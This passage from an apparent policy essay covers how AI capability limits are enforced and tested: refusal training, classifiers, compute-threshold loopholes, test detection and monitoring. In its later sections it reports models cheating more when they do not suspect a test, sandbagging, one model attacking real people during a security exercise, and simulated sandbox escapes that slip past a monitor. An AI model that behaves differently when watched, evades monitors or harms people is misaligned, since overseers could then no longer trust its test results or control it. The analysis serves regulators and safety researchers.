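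Refusals are also the easiest of these limits to undo for anyone who can fine-tune the model. Proud and Fram prepared six models to refuse questions about invented film directors, and gave three of them extra training to resist a different kind of tampering. By the first check, after eight steps of fine-tuning, all six had stopped refusing. Even an unaltered model may refuse less often in ordinary use than in tests, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

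A model can in principle refuse to pass on information it looks up as well as information it learned in training. But O'Brien and colleagues cite research showing that models often behave less safely once they have search tools.

Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Some researchers had worried that filtering would make refusals worse, because a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise a request about it. The finding is useful because, without refusal training, the token-filtered models still tried to answer health questions, although their answers were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

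### Classifiers on requests and answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate program that labels requests, answers or both as allowed or prohibited. As with software that looks for gun parts in 3D-printing files, the main difficulty is that prohibited requests are rare.

If 10 of 1,000,000 requests are prohibited, a classifier with the same rates as in the printer example (95 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent false alarms) catches 9 or 10 of them and blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests. Perfect detection would catch only half a request more on average. Reducing false alarms to 0.01 per cent would help much more, because the service would then block only about 100 legitimate requests. Almost all the blocked requests are legitimate, and a service that reports only its detection rate leaves them out.

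False alarms also affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a system developed by Anthropic, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent on chemistry questions from a general academic test but 26 per cent on a much harder set. If 1,000 of the million requests in the example came from chemists asking questions like the harder ones, the classifier would wrongly block about 260 of them. Many of the false alarms would therefore affect the people with the best reasons to ask technical questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink, but they cost more to run on every request.

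*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces that burden by checking in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on the signals inside the model as it works. The second combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the exchange. Suppose the first stage flags 2 per cent of legitimate requests and the second wrongly blocks 5 per cent of those. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent, and the second stage, which takes more computation, runs on only about one request in fifty. If each stage catches 97.5 per cent of the prohibited requests that reach it, the two together catch about 95 per cent, as in the example above.

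A classifier can examine an answer wherever the facts came from, so looking information up does not by itself defeat it. Fine-tuning the model does not alter a separate classifier, although it could upset a probe that depends on the model's internal signals. The developer can also replace a classifier without retraining the model, so this is the quickest response to a new law. However, people keep looking for requests the classifier does not recognise. Rathi and Radford note that users have bypassed even leading developers' defences using few resources.

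### Limiting access by user or region

A capability may be lawful for some users and prohibited for others. A vaccine laboratory, for example, has more reason than most people to ask about viruses. The developer can relax the classifier for approved customers, or it can use Roland's modules and switch on virology only for those customers. With the modules, other customers use a model that lacks the virology module, so they can uncover less through clever questioning. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. They also have not tested how well the modules work after a developer turns the model into a chatbot.

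O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement that makes use of filtering's main weakness. A company could train a model without information on hazardous biology, keep that information in a database, and give the model access to it only for trusted users. The company would have to protect the database, but could withdraw access without changing the model.

A region lock on a hosted model, like Ring's on face recognition, leaves the model itself unchanged. It also cannot satisfy a rule, such as the Dutch order on Grok, that protects people wherever the user is. Checking users is similarly limited, because an approved biologist can still misuse the virology module or share an answer.

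### Hosted models and models anyone can download

All of these limits are easier to maintain when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Customers send requests but never receive the parameters, so classifiers and access checks stay in place. The developer can also correct mistakes, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

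Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a classifier with it, but users decide whether to run the classifier, and identity checks and region locks no longer restrict access once copies circulate. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI recalled the GPT-4o update but could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

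For open-weight models, only changes to the parameters offer any lasting protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends assessing the risks of these models after malicious fine-tuning as well as in the form released. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper, objects that this contrast between hosted and downloadable models is too sharp. It notes that many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and that researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's downloadable Llama 2. The objection is right about fine-tuning services, and a developer that offers one cannot rely on refusal training alone. But the company can still inspect the customer's data, run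 a classifier on the altered model and close the account, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy.

### Whether blocking should count as compliance

A developer that blocks a capability without removing it can argue that this serves the purpose of most capability-specific rules. If nobody can get a prohibited picture or answer from the service, the people the law protects are as safe as if the model could not produce one. The EU's nudification ban roughly follows this reasoning, since its recitals accept refusals and output filters as safeguards. Requiring removal would also deprive people of knowledge they use lawfully. In Jin's experiments, the losses were mainly in biology and health, where a capable model could do a great deal of good.

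The argument against blocking a capability is that the model still has it, so the block works only while someone maintains it. People could use the capability if a classifier misses a request, a thief copies the parameters or a new owner drops the safeguards. California judges who apply the capability test to AI call software have reasoned similarly, considering what a vendor could do with a recording as well as what it does. Claims of removal could also mislead regulators, because a company that says it has "unlearned" a subject may mean only that the model no longer discusses it when asked directly.

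According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), whether a company can comply with a law by suppressing a model's output depends on the law's wording. If the law requires the company to remove particular data, suppression would probably not be enough. If it restricts what a system produces, suppression may be enough, though a court might still have to decide whether an answer that appears only under unusual and hostile use counts as a failure.

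There is a strong case for accepting a block on a hosted model as long as the developer keeps measuring how often the block fails, but the case is much weaker for an open-weight model. US regulators rejected radio scanners that owners could "readily" alter to receive phone calls, and a model that regains half of a lost skill from eight examples would have trouble passing a similar test. Filtering and deletion would do better, but no developer can yet promise that either is permanent. Because developers cannot currently prove complete removal, a law requiring it might in practice ban the release of open-weight models in the affected field.

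## Defining and testing a capability limit for AI

A legislature that wants to limit what an AI model can do has to specify how to tell whether a model exceeds the limit. It can use a proxy such as the amount of training computation, or it can use measured performance, the purpose a company sells the system for, or how easily someone could restore a blocked function. Each choice gives developers a different reason to change their products. Most also require measurement, which has become harder now that models often detect when they are being tested.

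### Four ways to write the limit

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), a figure developers can calculate before training starts. The rule gives developers a reason to get more capability from each counted operation, or to move work to a stage outside the count.

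The act also allows a decision based on performance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the compute threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power could cover ESM3, a protein model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP. A performance rule spares less capable models from the stricter duties, but it also spares capable models that score badly on the test.

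Deciding what score should count is also hard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify compliance. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill, came closer by covering any model likely to do as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The legislature dropped that wording before it passed the bill, which the governor then vetoed.

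Illinois's therapy law depends largely on an AI product's purpose. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it gives companies a reason to change how they describe their products, as when Earkick stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor.

Compliance with the US rule on radio scanners depends on how easily an owner could restore a function, which gives manufacturers a reason to seal the circuits. The "significant technical modification" clause in the EU's nudification ban is a related test. To apply such a test to AI, a regulator would have to specify how much fine-tuning a model must withstand, but the experiments on removing capabilities offer little basis for choosing a number.

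### Training compute as a threshold

For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the total training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet the model matched GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests.

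Developers can legally build models above a compute threshold, but they take on extra duties. In the EU, they must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California has since used the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, and New York used it in the RAISE Act, which its governor signed that December.

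*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends that officials be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its value.

A fixed limit on training compute covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two exceeded 10²⁶. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 and 81. If a law instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover its model, because the limit would depend on what its competitors trained.

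### Four routes to a stronger model below the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without crossing a threshold. The table combines their estimates with what the two main laws count:

| Route | Estimated effect | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
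| Fine-tuning a finished model | 15% more compute gives a detectable general improvement | Counts it | Counts it |
| Reusing another model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less compute | Counts generating the training data | No specific rule |
| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20 to 76% less compute | Probably counts both stages | Counts both stages |
| Computing more at run time | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per request | Does not count it | Does not count it |

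Fine-tuning saves no computation, so it helps a developer stay under the limit only if the law doesn't count the second stage. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but the 2023 executive order did not make clear whether the fine-tuning counted. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the original model was already over the limit.

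Most fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter, often less than 1 per cent of that used in the original training, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the point at which it amounts to retraining. They assumed that a model's prediction error is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵, where *C* is training compute, and that a 2 per cent fall in error is the smallest reliable improvement. That fall requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they rounded up to 15.

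Later rules have largely closed this gap. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation, and under its preamble this includes fine-tuning before release. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, whether or not that model was over the limit. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, a higher threshold than Pistillo and Villalobos recommend.

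Reuse is harder to count. In distillation, the most common form, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. The tenfold estimate is rough. In one comparison, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones, while another model needed 50 times less compute than the model it learned from. Some of the other examples are based on the reduction in model size, and a smaller model may not be as good.

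A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never sell it, and release only a student distilled from it. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but that is usually a small fraction of the computation used to train the teacher. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, addressed the problem more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

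Expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model, so the larger model starts out partly trained. Counting the compute from both stages prevents a developer from staying under a limit by splitting one large training run in two, but the total can still be lower than the compute needed to train the same model from scratch. Much of the evidence comes from small, older models such as BERT and GPT-2, so the reduction could be quite different for a leading model today.

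None of these laws counts run-time computation, which a developer can increase by having a model reason for longer or write many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising the computation per request by a factor of 100 to 1,000 generally reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. For mathematics and programming, the reduction can reach a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but it requires 100,000 to a million times more computation per request.

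That expense limits use of the technique, since the developer pays for training once but for run-time computation with every request. It is less of an obstacle to someone who wants a few very good answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach all ignore run-time computation. Including it would be awkward because customers often decide how long a model works on a problem, after the developer has had to determine whether the law applies.

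### Whether developers have stayed below on purpose

There is no public record of a developer keeping a model under a training threshold to avoid the legal duties. DeepSeek-V3 was well under the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek had few chips and wanted to save money. Nvidia's H20 chip is a much clearer case of staying under a limit, with a published specification 1.3 per cent below it.

AI developers also have less incentive to stay under the limit. Nvidia risked losing its sales in China if a chip went over the limit, whereas an AI developer that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP takes on testing and paperwork, which is usually a small burden for a company competing to have the best model.

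Still, the lack of a known case is weak evidence, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

Such checks are possible because cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, and software has identified AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested that software against customers trying to disguise their work, and cloud companies' records do not cover a developer's own data centres. Chips that securely count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become common enough for these checks.

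### What a capability test can show

A model that gives detailed and correct instructions for a prohibited task has the capability. If it fails, it may still have the capability, because the testers could have prompted it poorly, given it too little time or left out a tool that a real user would have. A test therefore establishes a minimum for what a model can do, but showing that the model complies with a legal limit requires knowing the maximum.

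Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty due to chance but does not make up for poorly chosen questions. If a model produces no prohibited answers in *n* independent attempts, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such attempts, the model could still produce 1,000 prohibited answers per million similar requests. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 attempts without a prohibited answer. Even then, the result applies only to requests like those in the test, and people who want a prohibited answer will try different ones.

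A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Models could sometimes sandbag when researchers told them to, but there was no evidence at the time that they did so unprompted.

Other tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it follows a restriction when breaking it would be easier. Rules that count a model's refusal as compliance depend on this kind of test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and still break the rule once deployed.

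### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and programming sessions, then asked each model which kind it was reading. Given one record of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

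In that experiment, researchers asked the models directly. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, without being asked, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The result doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or acted differently because of it, but it leaves testers very few cases in which the possibility did not come up.

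Studies disagree about what recognition does to behaviour:

- **Better behaviour in tests.** peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It did so in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.
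- **A similar pattern with robots.** In simulated robot-control tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash unsafe in 24 per cent of the runs where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. This is only a correlation, since the most artificial scenes may also have been the easiest to handle safely. In one run the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, and then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.
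- **Worse behaviour in tests.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results a great deal. The correct purpose and an incorrect one pushed them in opposite directions.

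A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse as a result, so its score could be too good or too bad. A regulator could not correct for this by adjusting every score by the same amount. If a law allowed cheating in at most 10 per cent of runs, peralice's figures suggest that Fable 5.2 would pass or fail depending on one sentence in the prompt.

A test result that shows harmful behaviour is easier to use than one that shows none. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise, and in later replications it often reasoned that such targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its justifications for this belief were invalid. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing in the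 test is real.

### The comparison with Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used inputs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test procedure, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, it reduced them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the difference by driving the cars on roads with portable emissions equipment.

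In both cases a regulator gets a result that may not hold outside the test, but the intent differs. Volkswagen's employees wrote the software to deceive regulators, and the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. There is no evidence that Anthropic designed Claude Mythos 5.2 to recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite research in which this kind of reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 model from training meant only to make it more capable. A developer would be closer to Volkswagen's position if it knew that its model behaved worse in real use and gave a regulator the test results without saying so.

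The lack of intent makes the problem harder to fix in one respect, because an AI developer has no specific instructions to delete. Volkswagen's engineers could find the instructions that caused the cheating, so the company could recall cars and replace the software.

US emissions regulations define a defeat device by its effect, so regulators do not have to prove intent. With some exceptions, any part of the design that makes pollution controls less effective in normal driving counts as one. An AI rule could similarly limit the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, whatever the cause. The regulator would then have to measure behaviour in both settings.

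### Independent laboratories

Testing by an outside laboratory guards against dishonest or careless reporting. For this reason, a January 2026 condition requires a US laboratory to confirm the specifications of chips bound for China. This works well for chips because a processor does not run more slowly because it is being tested. Independent measurement of training compute would help in the same way.

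Independent testing does much less to address the problem of models recognising tests. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but in nearly every case it tested, Claude Mythos 5.2 still considered that it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

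A law that requires independent testing therefore has to specify what happens when the laboratory can't reach a conclusion. If the developer may release the model anyway, the requirement has little force. If the developer can't release it, they have a reason to train the model to stop mentioning tests, which could make the results look cleaner without making them more accurate. A model's silence about tests is already poor evidence that it doesn't suspect one. *SayDo* found no sign of suspicion in the summaries of Fable 5.2's reasoning, yet the same model cheated far less in peralice's experiment when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

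Outsiders can learn more if they see how the developer runs its own tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described an agreement for the organisation's staff to work at OpenAI for six weeks. They will examine how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating, and report their findings to OpenAI and the public. The pilot is short and depends on OpenAI's agreement, so it is not equivalent to testing by a laboratory that a regulator can send in.

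### Testing after release

After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union began requiring emissions tests on real roads. The closest equivalent for AI is to examine records of what a model does for real customers, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Comparing those records with test results shows how much the two differ and in which direction, and OpenAI has started to track this difference. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a system for reporting harm after release, as regulators already have in other fields.

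Developers can make pre-release tests more realistic by taking real conversations and having the new model write the replies. However, Li and colleagues found that these conversations keep traces of the model that originally took part, and that these traces affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after the researchers had replaced its last nine messages.

Watching a model in use also requires a monitor that notices problems. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, AISI had models try to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 per cent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 per cent of all runs, so about 16 per cent of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor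 caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Testing after release suits harms that are frequent and reversible, such as a chatbot sometimes giving therapy in Illinois. If privacy law allows, the developer can read a sample of conversations, find the failures and correct the model. This works poorly for open-weight models, because their developers do not see how people use them. For a capability such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a regulator cannot wait for real cases, so it has to rely on tests before release, even when the model may detect that it is being tested.
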